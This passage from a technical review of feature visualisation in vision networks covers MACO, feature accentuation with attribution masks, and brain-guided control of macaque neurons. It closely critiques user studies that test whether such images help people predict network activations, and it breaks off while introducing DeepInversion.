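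*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used MACO in this way to compare networks. It trained one autoencoder with 6,144 concepts on the final layers of three models: DINOv2 (trained on images without labels), SigLIP (trained on images and text) and a ViT trained on ImageNet classes. Because the models share these concepts, MACO could make an image of the same concept for each model. The results included curves, crosses, round objects, keypads and objects photographed from above.

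For simpler concepts, patterns appeared at a larger scale in the DINOv2 images than in those from the other models. Photographs supported this for curves, to which DINOv2 responded more strongly than the other models, particularly when the curves were large. For a concept that the researchers called "brown grass", some of the MACO images contained birds, although in photographs the concept was active on the grass. The researchers suggest that animals also influence the concept. If so, the synthetic images revealed something that the photographs had not. However, MACO must use a fixed amount of energy at every frequency, so it may have added a bird that contributed little to the activation. Testing the concept on photographs of similar birds without grass would show whether birds activate it.

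Not everyone uses MACO for these features. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing networks through sparse-autoencoder features, goes back to optimising pixels with random transformations and two penalties:

maximise z_k(x) − λ₁ ‖x‖² − λ₂ TV(x)

Here ‖x‖² penalises large pixel values and TV is the total variation penalty. Its user has to choose both weights.

The largest application so far combines MACO with real photographs. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 32,000 concepts from DINOv2 and released them in an interactive tool. To visualise each concept, they started from the photographs that activated it most and ran 1,024 steps of feature accentuation with MACO's constraint on the magnitudes. Much of these images' natural appearance therefore comes from the photographs, so they do not show what phase optimisation can recover from noise.

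Starting from a photograph may be a way to avoid zero gradients. The autoencoder keeps about eight concepts active for each token and sets the others to zero, and a concept set to zero has a zero gradient. A search that starts from random noise may therefore have no gradient to follow, unless it uses the values from before this step. A photograph that already activates the concept avoids this problem.

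## How does feature accentuation work on a real photograph, and what has it shown?

Feature accentuation starts from a photograph, the seed image, and exaggerates whatever in it activates the target. A visualisation that starts from noise gives a typical picture for the target, but can be hard to relate to a particular photograph. *Feature Accentuation* gives the example of a photograph of an iguana that activates several class logits in InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). An attribution map shows which part of the photograph raised each logit, but not what the network detected there. Accentuation produces a separate altered version of the photograph for each class, in which the relevant details are easier to see.

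If the standard Fourier method starts from a photograph and nothing keeps the image close to the original, hallucinated patterns spread across the whole frame, as in the pictures made with Google's DeepDream in 2015. If the optimiser has to keep the pixels close to their original values, it raises the activation through invisible changes, as an adversarial attack does. Other researchers had produced visible and meaningful changes, but they needed either a network trained to resist such attacks or a second network that guided the search towards realistic images. Hamblin and colleagues designed feature accentuation to work on ordinary networks without this help.

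### The penalty for leaving the photograph

Their method subtracts a penalty from the standard objective. Write x₀ for the seed image, f for the target's activation and a(x) for the activations of an early layer, known as the regularisation layer. The optimiser looks for

x* = arg max_x E_τ∼T [ f(τ(x)) − λ · ‖a(τ(x)) − a(τ(x₀))‖ ]

The penalty is a weight λ times the straight-line distance between the early-layer activations of the altered image and those of the original. The parameters are still Fourier coefficients, initialised to reproduce the photograph.

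The program applies the same random transformation τ, such as a crop, to both images, so the distance between their activations starts at zero and grows only as the optimiser changes the picture. If the program cropped only the altered image, the activations would differ before the optimiser changed anything, and the penalty would mostly measure the effect of the crop.

It is useful that the distance in this formula is not squared, because if λ is high enough, no small change improves the objective and the photograph stays as it is. Suppose a change to the photograph raises the target by 2 and moves the early activations by 4. With λ = 0.1, the change improves the objective by 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, but with λ = 1 it worsens the objective by 2. Making the change smaller does not help, because for small changes the gain and the penalty shrink in proportion. If the distance were squared, a tenth of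 the change would carry only a hundredth of the penalty, so some very faint alteration would always improve the objective.

### Why distance in pixels is a poor measure

Hamblin and colleagues use three grey images to explain why they chose an early layer. One is uniformly dark, one is uniformly light, and one has stripes of both shades. To a person, the striped image is the odd one out, but by pixel distance it lies between the other two.

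For example, if the shades are 0.50 and 0.52 and each image has 10,000 pixels, the uniform images differ by 0.02 at every pixel, so the distance between them is 0.02 · √10,000 = 2. The striped image differs from either of them at half the pixels, so its distance from each is 0.02 · √5,000, or about 1.4. A simple edge filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour turns both uniform images to zero everywhere, so the distance between them becomes zero. If the stripes are one pixel wide, the filtered striped image is +0.02 or −0.02 at every pixel, and its distance from either uniform image is 2.

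Early layers of a vision network contain many filters of this kind, and Hamblin and colleagues confirmed that the striped image is far from the uniform ones in those layers. A faint pattern adds little to a penalty on pixel distance, and in their tests with that penalty, such patterns appeared all over the picture, including the background. The same pattern adds much more to a penalty on early activations. With this penalty, the remaining changes were concentrated on the relevant objects, and those in the background were smooth.

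By Parseval's theorem, a wave of a given strength adds the same amount to the pixel distance at any frequency. Penalising pixel distance therefore discourages the high-frequency waves that cause trouble in ordinary feature visualisation no more than it discourages low-frequency waves of the same strength.

Regularising in a late layer causes a different problem. Late layers discard much of the detail in an image, so many different pictures have nearly the same late activations, and the optimiser can change the photograph a lot with little penalty. Hamblin and colleagues saw distortions like those in feature inversion when they used late layers, while several early layers gave similar, good results. They mostly used mixed3a, an early layer of InceptionV1, and in other networks the ReLU layer closest to a quarter of the way through. The best choice also seems to depend on which layer contains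 the target.

### Crops, noise and step size

At each step, the program averages the objective over 16 random crops, which range in width from 5 to 99 per cent of the image and are equally likely to fall anywhere in it. (According to Hamblin and colleagues, MACO's original crops favoured the centre.) Small crops sharpen the details because the optimiser is in effect editing an enlarged part of the picture. But when all the crops are small, tiny hallucinations appear throughout the image. Each one activates the target in close-up but has little to do with the network's response to the whole photograph. Mixing large and small crops at every step reduces this problem.

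Single-neuron targets need larger crops, so Hamblin and colleagues set the minimum crop width for them at 60 per cent. A neuron responds to one region of the image, and a very small crop would often leave out most of that region.

Accentuation worked without noise, and moderate noise tended to confine the changes to fewer areas. With strong noise, the penalty dominated and the photograph did not visibly change.

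A run usually takes 100 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. Rates that work well from random noise can be too high when starting from a photograph, because the image changes drastically in the first few steps and never returns to something close to the original. This is likely because the distance penalty starts at zero and has no effect on the first step, while Adam takes a full-sized first step even where the gradient is small. A large early change does no harm when starting from noise, since there is no image to preserve.

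### Finding a value for λ

When λ is very small, the result looks the same as an accentuation with no penalty, and when λ is very large, it looks the same as the seed. The result changes visibly only between these extremes, in a range Hamblin and colleagues call the "sensitive region". A user can find this region without looking at the finished images by measuring the distance ‖a(x*) − a(x₀)‖ for each one, because the distance changes with λ only inside the region.

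To see how much this region of λ varies, the researchers accentuated 50 random photographs, each towards its second-highest logit in InceptionV1 and in VGG11, with λ from one millionth to one million. The region differed considerably between the two networks but much less between photographs. A user can therefore usually choose λ once for a given network and layer and reuse it for other images.

The form of the loss may explain this. λ converts a distance in the early layer into units of the target's activation. If one network had early activations twice as large as another's but was otherwise identical, its distances would also be twice as large, so its λ should be half as large. Such differences in scale come from the network's weights, which are the same for every photograph.

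Choosing a value within the sensitive region is still a matter of taste. Raising the value makes the image look more like the photograph but makes the feature less obvious. To compare layers and parametrisations, Hamblin and colleagues tried six values from 0.05 to 10 for each and kept the most natural-looking image. This gives every option a fair chance of looking good, but it also means that the images they compared were selected by eye.

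### A school bus on an iguana

Accentuation can change parts of a photograph where the network did not detect the feature, so the changes are not a reliable map of where the photograph contains it. Hamblin and colleagues accentuated the iguana photograph towards the logits that it activated least, including "school bus". The picture changed a great deal, although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in the original.

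The amount of change is misleading in the opposite case too. A photograph that already shows the feature as strongly as possible would hardly change, because the optimiser has no way to raise the activation further. The amount of change therefore doesn't show whether the photograph already contained the feature.

Hamblin and colleagues therefore put a mask over the accentuated image, based on an attribution map of the original photograph. Attribution maps normally take their scale from a single image, with the strongest region shown as fully important. This would not help the iguana, because the region least unlike a school bus would still get full marks. Their solution is to take the scale from many photographs. They collect the attribution values u from every position in a large set of images and choose two percentiles, with values P₁ and P₂. The mask's opacity at each position is then

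m(u) = 0 if u ≤ P₁, (u − P₁)/(P₂ − P₁) if P₁ < u < P₂, and 1 if u ≥ P₂

Suppose P₁ = 2 and P₂ = 6. A region with an attribution of 3 is a quarter visible, and one with an attribution of 7 is completely visible. If the iguana's values for "school bus" never exceed 0.5, the mask correctly hides the entire accentuation. An image full of bananas, however, can remain visible throughout.

The mask works with any attribution method, but it is only as reliable as that method. It also depends on the set of photographs, because P₂ is a percentile and roughly the same share of positions in the set is always fully visible. If none of the photographs contained a school bus, the mask would still reveal the highest-scoring positions. The user therefore needs a set that includes clear examples of the feature, or must check what the most strongly activating photographs contain.

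### MACO with the photograph's own magnitudes

When Hamblin and colleagues tried MACO for accentuation, they replaced its usual average magnitudes with those of the seed image and started from the seed's own phases:

x = F⁻¹(|F(x₀)| ⊙ exp(iφ)), with φ starting at the phase of F(x₀)

At the start, x is identical to x₀. Hamblin and colleagues compared this MACO version on InceptionV1 with the standard Fourier method and with pixel optimisation. Pixel optimisation produced adversarial noise, while the other two methods produced visible and meaningful changes. The MACO images were slightly noisier and had less contrast than the Fourier ones. The team judged MACO over-constrained for this purpose and used the standard Fourier method for the rest of their work.

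Their judgement makes sense because fixing the magnitude also fixes the image's overall contrast. The standard method can strengthen an object's texture by adding contrast, but MACO has to take that contrast from elsewhere in the image. If the object and the background each contained half of the energy of the fine waves, doubling the object's share would leave none for the background. The penalty, however, discourages changes to the background, so a compromise between the two constraints could well leave a weaker feature and some misplaced fine detail.

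Hamblin and colleagues nevertheless suggest that MACO may suit deeper models, where high frequencies are harder to control, but they did not test this. They ran most of their experiments on InceptionV1 and also show examples from AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18. All are convolutional networks, and none is as deep as the ResNet-50s that caused problems for the standard method. The DINOv2 images by Fel, Wang and colleagues use MACO's constraint but are not a comparison with the Fourier version.

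### Explaining misclassified photographs

Accentuation can be used to find out why a network mislabelled a photograph. The user exaggerates the predicted class and looks at which details turn into it. InceptionV1 labelled a barber shop as a truck, and the accentuated picture suggested that it had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of the vehicle. In an archery photograph that it labelled as a chainsaw, the orange-tipped arrows resembled the handle and their grey shafts the blade.

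Hamblin and colleagues made the masks for these pictures with Grad-CAM, an attribution method that builds a coarse map from a layer's activations and gradients. The masks help rule out a repeat of the school-bus problem, because they show that the network's response came from roughly the right area. They do not establish that the network was responding to the curtain as a truck's side before the optimiser altered it. The optimiser would have made whatever changes most easily produced a truck either way, and the curtain might have been easy to change.

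A direct test would be to cover the curtain, or replace it with a smooth one, and measure the truck logit. The explanation would be much more convincing if the logit fell sharply and covering an equally large area elsewhere made little difference. Without such a test, each accentuation is a specific and plausible hypothesis. It still offers more than an attribution map, which could highlight the curtain but not show what the network had mistaken it for.

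Accentuation also works on channels inside the network, which have no class names to indicate what they detect. A single channel can respond to things that look quite different from one photograph to another. Accentuating several of these photographs shows each of those things in its own setting, while a visualisation that starts from noise tends to converge on one of them. The channel's own activation map can serve as the mask, since it shows where in the image the channel responded.

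Hamblin and colleagues add to the examples a human experiment and a measure called path similarity, which compares an image's activations in every layer with those from natural images.

### Randomised weights

An explanation of a network should change if the network's weights change, but some attribution methods produce almost the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights, because they mostly trace edges in the photograph. In the usual check, called cascading randomisation, the researcher replaces the weights of more and more layers with random numbers and sees whether the explanation changes.

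Hamblin and colleagues applied feature accentuation to a photograph of a junco, a small bird, using its four most active logits, all for bird classes. With the trained network, accentuating each logit made the photograph look more like that logit's bird. After they randomised some of the network's layers, the changes seemed to go towards random targets. After they randomised more layers, the photograph stopped changing.

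The first part of this result is more informative because it shows that the accentuations depend on the trained weights and do not merely sharpen whatever the photograph contains. The last part could be due to the choice of λ. Hamblin and colleagues kept λ at 0.1 throughout, but the sensitive region depends on the network, and randomising layers effectively creates a new one. They note that the penalty came to dominate, so λ = 0.1 was probably too high for the later stages. Finding a suitable λ at each stage would show what accentuation does with random weights.

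The check is easy to pass for a method that follows the network's gradient at every step. It rules out explanations that don't depend on the network's weights, but an adversarial attack would pass it too.

### From network features to brain regions

Neuroscientists have found a different use for accentuation. They often predict the response of a neuron or brain region with an encoding model, which is a neural network followed by a linear regression. The network turns an image into activations a(x), and the regression finds weights v such that

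predicted response = v · a(x) + b

The weights v form a direction in the layer's activation space, so accentuation can target it like any other direction. The altered photograph shows what the model predicts the neuron will respond to. Researchers can test this prediction by showing the photograph to a person or an animal and measuring the neuron's response.

In *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, Prince, Park and colleagues (2024) tried the first half of this procedure with human brain scans. They fitted encoding models to one face-selective brain region and two scene-selective ones, using 500 images for each of two people. One test photograph showed several people in a room. Accentuating it towards the face region highly exaggerated the faces and barely changed the background. Accentuating it towards one of the scene regions made the people disappear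 and the walls more prominent.

They checked the altered pictures with encoding models rather than by showing them to anyone in a scanner. Pictures made with one person's model also raised or lowered the activity predicted by the other person's model. They describe this as relatively unsurprising, since the two models were already correlated.

### Controlling neurons in macaques

A year later, in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested which of two networks made the better encoding model. They recorded from two macaques, in face-responsive patches of the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. One network was a standard ResNet-50. The other was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, meaning it was trained on images altered to mislead it, which made it less sensitive to tiny changes.

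They fitted both encoding models to each recording site's responses to 800 photographs. At many sites the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well, so they would have looked equivalent on an ordinary benchmark.

They then chose the five most reliable sites and ten seed photographs. For each site and model, they turned every seed into a series of 11 images, 110 in total, whose predicted responses rose in steps from below the response to the original photograph to above it. The next day they showed the images to the monkey and calculated, for each seed, the correlation between the intended and measured responses. The table gives the averages, with the standard deviation across the five sites.

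| | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 ± 0.055 | 0.470 ± 0.116 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 ± 0.123 | 0.308 ± 0.189 |

The gap is about 0.4 in both animals, which is large compared with the variation between sites. A correlation of 0.855 accounts for about 73 per cent of the variance in firing, and one of 0.470 for about 22 per cent. The pictures from the robust network emphasised the contours of faces, while those from the standard network mostly changed local texture such as hair and fur.

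In a second test, the researchers synthesised images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that firing rose when the robust model predicted a rise and fell when the standard model predicted one. Relying on the features that only the standard model used therefore led to predictions in the wrong direction for these images.

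In *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, Wang (2025) extends the group's comparison to recordings from five macaques in three visual areas (V3, V4 and the front part of the inferotemporal cortex) and to encoding models based on ten networks, including vision transformers. All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to photographs about equally well. Adversarially trained ResNets and transformers again gave the best control, with correlations above 0.8 for some recording channels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites a full 2026 paper by Prince, Wang and others as also finding that adversarially trained models control neurons more strongly than non-robust ones.

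These correlations measure whether firing followed the intended steps, not whether it reached the intended level. A neuron whose firing rose by only a tenth of the predicted amount at every step would still have a correlation of 1, apart from noise, which hides small effects more than large ones. The researchers matched the two sets of images by predicted response, not by how much the images had changed. A robust network reacts less to small alterations, so its images probably had to change more to reach the same predicted level. A larger change may drive a neuron more reliably, whichever network was used to design it.

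Small changes can also be effective, though. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used a network to design nearly invisible changes to photographs, also targeting the inferotemporal cortex of macaques. At one site, the original photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the altered ones averaged 514. According to Reznik and colleagues, this network was also adversarially trained. Its success suggests that the type of model matters even when the changes are small. Running both ResNet-50s with the same limit on pixel change would better separate the two explanations.

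Invisible alterations are one of the two failures that feature accentuation was designed to avoid. They are useful for controlling a neuron, because the rest of the scene stays the same for the viewer, but they do little to explain what the neuron responds to.

### Why a good predictor can control neurons badly

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that the models that failed at control tended to change the high spatial frequencies of the photographs, to which the neurons responded weakly. They explain this with a simplified linear model in which the response to an image with features x is w · x.

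Predictions on photographs depend on w only through the features that vary between photographs. Fine detail varies little, so an error in its weight hardly affects the prediction. Accentuation, however, moves the image in the direction of w, including any errors in w.

Suppose a broad feature has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs and a fine feature has a standard deviation of 0.01. A neuron responds only to the broad feature, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the regression has given the model weights of (1, 2). On photographs, the fine feature adds an error with a standard deviation of only 0.02, so the model's predictions correlate almost perfectly with the neuron's responses. Moving an image one unit in the direction of the model's weights raises the prediction by √5, or about 2.24, but raises the neuron's response by only 1/√5, or about 0.45, which is a fifth of the predicted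 effect. Most of the change to the image is in fine detail that has no effect on the neuron.

The example also explains why some models that cannot drive neurons with their own images can still predict which images from other models will drive them. If another model moves the image by one unit along the broad feature alone, the faulty model correctly predicts a rise of 1. Its error shows up only in images with unusual amounts of fine detail, which the better models do not make.

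Real encoding models contain a deep network as well as a regression, and the network has its own sensitivities. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that imperceptible changes to images drastically shifted the predictions of standard encoding models, while shuffled noise of the same size had little effect. Models based on robust networks were considerably more stable.

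However, robust networks are not a general substitute for human or animal vision. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two proposed labels. They then tested 17 other robust classifiers on the same images. These classifiers agreed with an average participant 67 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

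The macaque results mean that a network can predict a neuron's responses well and still rely on different features from the neuron. The fur-like textures drove the neurons poorly, but they may have accurately shown what the standard encoding model had learned. Wang and colleagues propose keeping future accentuations closer to the range of natural images. Fixing the magnitudes to those of the seed, as in MACO, would be one way to do this. It might improve control of the neurons, but it would also hide the errors in the model's weights that the original experiment exposed.

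## Do these images help people predict what a network responds to?

If a visualisation explains part of a network, people who have seen it should be better at predicting which pictures activate that part. Researchers test this by showing people example images for one channel or class and asking which of two new pictures activates it more, so guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. In these tests, MACO's images helped people more than the standard method's did, and feature accentuations helped slightly. However, anyone with a dataset can look up the photographs that activate a channel most, and in earlier experiments such photographs helped at least as much as synthetic images.

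### Photographs and the standard method

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested the 2017 method on channels of InceptionV1. Ten participants saw nine images that activated a channel most and nine that activated it least. These examples were synthetic in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others. The participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. They chose correctly more often, and answered 3.7 seconds faster, when the examples were photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants. Accuracy was about the same for random channels as for channels hand-picked for their especially clear visualisations.

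This task may favour photographs as examples because the pictures participants judged were also photographs. If the examples and one of the two choices show dogs, a participant can pick that choice without knowing which part of the dog matters. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how networks respond to natural images.

A later experiment made it harder for participants to answer by resemblance. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) started with a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a different part covered by a plain square 40 per cent as wide as the image. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.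 Synthetic images should help them choose correctly if, as Olah and colleagues argued, such images separate what causes an activation from what merely appears beside it in photographs.

| Experiment | No examples | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different photographs, laboratory, 2020 | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two different photographs, online, 2021 | not tested | 65% | 84% |
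| Two covered copies of one photograph, online, 2021 | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

In the test with covered copies, both kinds of example helped a little, and neither was better. A mixture of the two gave similar results, as did photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The simple rule of always choosing the copy that showed more of the photograph's main object came close, scoring 63 per cent.

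The middle row of the table comes from the same 2021 study, which repeated the earlier task with 130 people in each group. Photographs were again clearly more helpful, so their advantage depends on the task. Much of it may come from overall resemblance, which doesn't help when both choices are copies of one photograph. But the test with covered copies was also hard, which left little room for any kind of example to stand out. *Feature Accentuation* cites both studies as evidence that photographs work better than conventional visualisations, but in the 2021 study this was true only of the repeated task.

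### Larger networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the original task to more than 1,900 people to find out whether larger networks are easier to understand. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. With photographs as examples, people were right around 80 per cent of the time for every network. GoogLeNet was the oldest network, and none of the others was easier to interpret. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, did slightly worse. Synthetic images helped less than photographs on every network for which the researchers had both.

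The researchers made no visualisations for vision transformers because they thought no generally accepted method existed, and they found one step in the method of Ghiasi and colleagues hard to justify. Their results therefore leave open whether visualisations help people predict what a transformer responds to.

Synthetic images of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, though still much less than photographs did. This is consistent with the idea that sensitivity to tiny changes spoils the visualisations of ordinary networks.

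The test originally asked people to choose between the photographs with the highest and lowest activations in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it on two ResNet-50s with slightly less extreme choices, taken from the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. People who can recognise a channel's most extreme responses may therefore know little about its ordinary behaviour.

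### The MACO experiment

Fel and colleagues adapted the test with covered copies. They recruited 191 people online in September 2023 and analysed the answers of 174. They assigned participants at random to one of four groups. One group saw images from the standard method, one saw MACO images with the transparency map, one saw MACO images without it, and the control group saw an empty panel.

The targets were the logits of 19 ImageNet classes, including peacock, llama, cowboy boot and broccoli, in VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. Each participant answered 57 questions, one for every combination of class and network. Each question showed two copies of the same photograph, both partly covered. Participants outside the control group also saw four visualisations of the class. There were three photographs per class, so nobody had to see the same one twice.

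The researchers analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer. If the probability of a correct answer is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A difference of β in log-odds multiplies the odds by exp(β), which is called the odds ratio.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
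| MACO with the map, against no images | 0.69 | 1.99 |
| MACO without the map, against no images | 0.92 | 2.51 |
| MACO with the map, against the standard method | 0.43 | 1.54 |
| MACO without the map, against the standard method | 0.66 | 1.93 |

All four differences are statistically significant. If participants without images were right 60 per cent of the time, as in the 2021 experiment, their odds of being right would be 1.5. MACO would then raise their accuracy to about 75 per cent with the map and about 79 per cent without it.

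MACO helped more than the standard method, which may well have helped a little even though it did not differ significantly from no images. Subtracting one difference in the table from another (0.69 − 0.43) leaves 0.26 in favour of the standard method over no images, or an odds ratio of 1.30. This is close to the odds ratio of 1.35 in the 2021 experiment, where synthetic images significantly raised accuracy from 60 to 67 per cent. The standard errors for MACO's differences are all 0.13. If the same applies here, 0.26 is two standard errors, which is borderline on its own and not significant after correction for the six comparisons between groups.

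Participants did slightly better without the transparency map than with it, but this difference was not significant either. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that hiding the less important parts of an image helps viewers.

The ViT was the hardest network to predict. The odds of a correct answer were 1.63 times as high for ResNet50 as for the ViT, and 1.42 times as high for VGG16. These ratios combine all four groups, including the one that saw no visualisations, so part of the difficulty may come from the covered photographs rather than the visualisations.

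Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the standard method does not. Their regression does not test this directly, because it estimates a single effect of MACO across all three networks, including VGG16, on which the standard method is supposed to work. They also fitted a version that let the effect differ between networks, then chose between the two versions using the Akaike Information Criterion, which balances fit against complexity (lower is better). The simpler version scored 11,481 and the other 11,482, a negligible difference. The data therefore leave open whether MACO's advantage is larger on deeper networks.

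### Is it enough to recognise the class?

Suppose a photograph shows a peacock next to a bench. One copy has a square over the peacock's neck and the other has a square over the bench. A participant who sees four MACO images of peacocks can tell that the network responds to peacocks and chooses the copy with the covered bench, but the word "peacock" would have been just as useful as the images.

In some questions, both squares covered parts of the same object, so participants had to do more than identify the class. They had to judge which part mattered more. Fel and colleagues do not report the two kinds of question separately, so their results don't show how much of MACO's benefit came from identifying the class. Testing a group that saw only the class name would have measured this.

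This was less of a problem in the 2021 experiment because it used channels inside the network. Zimmermann and colleagues checked how often their example photographs had the same ImageNet label as the photograph in the question, and found little overlap. In the MACO experiment, the examples and the target belonged to the same class by design.

The result still shows that people can recognise enough in MACO's images to use them. This agrees with the transfer scores, in which other classifiers recognised MACO's images more often than the standard method's. But researchers already know which class a logit represents. They need visualisations most for channels and concepts that have no name, and the experiment included none of these.

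The position of the second square also affects how widely the result applies. In a pilot with 42 people, the researchers placed it where it left the logit highest, as in the 2021 experiment, which was often on the background. Even the control group answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly. Doubling those odds would raise accuracy only to about 91 per cent, leaving little room to compare methods. For the main experiment, they moved the second square onto an object of another class or another part of the same object.

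This change was sensible, but it made the questions depend more on knowing the target. MACO's odds ratios describe its benefit on these questions. The benefit could be smaller on photographs where the answer is easy to guess, or for less extreme choices, since the first square always covered the part that mattered most to the logit.

The 17 people left out of the analysis all scored significantly below chance, which means 21 or fewer correct answers out of 57. Someone who guesses has about a 3 per cent chance of scoring this low, so even if all 191 participants had guessed, only about six would be expected to do so. Some of the 17 had probably misunderstood the question and chosen the copy in which the important part was hidden, which would be a good reason to exclude them. But excluding low scorers raises a group's average, and Fel and colleagues do not report how many people they excluded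 from each group.

The regression allowed for some classes being harder than others, but not for MACO helping more with some classes than others. With only 19 classes, the standard errors probably understate the uncertainty about how well MACO would work on the rest of ImageNet.

The most important omission is a group with photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge the earlier evidence that photographs are more useful than feature visualisations, but did not test whether MACO changes this. Four photographs of peacocks would identify the class at least as clearly as four MACO images, so they would probably do as well or better on this task. The experiment is good evidence that MACO improves on the standard method for class logits, and no evidence that it improves on photographs. (*VITAL* has user studies of its own, which the next section covers.)

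### The accentuation experiment

Hamblin and colleagues compared their method with photographs in a situation chosen to be difficult for photographs. The photograph that activates a channel most may not explain why the channel also responds to a very different photograph, but an accentuation of that second photograph might.

For *Feature Accentuation*, they picked 50 random channels in one layer of InceptionV1, called mixed4e, and prepared one question for each:

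1. They found the piece of an ImageNet photograph that activated the channel most. This was the example for the photograph group.
2. From the 1,000 strongest activations, they chose the piece least similar to that example, judged by all the activations in the layer. This was the seed image.
3. They accentuated the channel in the seed image for the accentuation group.
4. They chose two further pieces that were about equally similar to the seed image. One activated the channel strongly and the other did not activate it at all.

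Participants had to identify the piece that activated the channel. A third group had no explanation.

| Explanation | Average accuracy | Channels for which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| Photograph with the highest activation | 55.9% | 14 |
| Accentuation | 58.4% | 22 |

The group without an explanation scored almost exactly at chance, so matching the two choices for similarity removed the obvious clues. The other groups did only slightly better. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, a score of 58.4 per cent would mean they knew it about 17 per cent of the time, and a score of 55.9 per cent would mean they knew it about 12 per cent of the time.

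The count of channels is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the explanations had no effect, each condition would come first for about 17 of the 50 channels, and 22 is about one and a half standard deviations above that. Having no explanation also came first more often than having a photograph. (The counts add up to 53, presumably because of ties.)

### What does the significance test compare?

Hamblin and colleagues report that accentuation gave better accuracy (two-sample t-test, p = .021), but they do not specify whether the comparison group was given photographs or no explanation. The finding would be much stronger if the group was given photographs, because it would mean that accentuations help more than the obvious alternative, rather than only that they help.

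The published standard errors are probably too large, so they don't establish whether the differences are significant. They are about 5 percentage points for each group, which would make neither difference significant. They match the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) for about 98 people who answer one question each. If every participant answered all 50 questions, as seems likely for a five-minute experiment, each average is based on nearly 5,000 answers and is more precise than the published errors imply.

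The p-value itself gives some clues, but they depend on what the test treated as a data point:

- **Channels.** If the test compared 50 channel averages from each group, a difference of 8.1 points (accentuation against no explanation) gives p = .021 when the averages have a standard deviation of about 17 points. This is plausible. A difference of 2.5 points (accentuation against photographs) would need a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is roughly what chance alone produces with 98 answers per channel. Channels would then have to be almost equally difficult, whereas the 2021 experiment found large differences between them.
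- **Participants.** If the test compared the scores of individual people, luck on 50 questions would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points. A difference of 2.5 points would then give a p-value close to .021, and a difference of 8.1 points would give one far smaller. In this case the comparison must be with photographs.

The channels reading is slightly more likely, because *Feature Accentuation* describes the improvement as an average "across features". If so, the test supports only the claim that accentuation is better than no explanation, and accentuation's 2.5-point lead over photographs is untested.

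The stated total is also 298 participants, but the groups of 98 for accentuation, 97 for photographs and 98 for no explanation add up to 293. Five people could not change the averages much, but they could matter for a difference as small as 2.5 points.

Even a significant lead over photographs would be a lead over a weak comparison, because the photograph group had only one example and the researchers had chosen the seed image to be unlike it. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, accuracy rose from 73 per cent with one photograph to 91 per cent with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Several photographs, including some that resemble the seed image, would be a fairer comparison. The accentuation experiment also had no group with an ordinary visualisation of the same channel, so it does not show whether starting from the seed image made the accentuations useful.

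## How does the phase-only constraint compare with methods that use more knowledge of real images?

Several methods take more from real photographs than MACO does, and their images usually look more natural.

| Method | What it takes from real images |
|---|---|
| MACO | the average magnitude at each frequency |
| DeepInversion | the mean and variance of every channel over the training images |
| VITAL | all the activations that a chosen set of photographs causes in several layers |
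| Generator-based methods | a second network, trained to produce realistic images |

The order of the methods depends on what their numbers describe, not on how many numbers they use. MACO's spectrum for a colour image 224 pixels wide has about 75,000 magnitudes, more than the 53,120 means and variances stored in a ResNet50. But the spectrum describes only waves, while the stored statistics describe features at every depth of the network, from edges to parts of objects.

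*Feature Visualization* places such methods on a scale from adversarial noise to photographs from the dataset. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures but increase the risk of misleading correlations. For example, if a channel responds only to a bird's beak, a generator trained on photographs can hardly draw the beak without the rest of the bird, and it will often add a branch for the bird to sit on. MACO also has to fill the image with something, but the average spectrum it uses contains no birds or branches. A recognisable branch in a MACO image is therefore better evidence that the network responds to branches.

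### DeepInversion

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using its mean and variance. During training, these layers keep running averages of both, and the finished network still holds them. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used these averages to make synthetic images more realistic, a method they call DeepInversion. The optimiser raises the probability of a class while keeping this penalty low:

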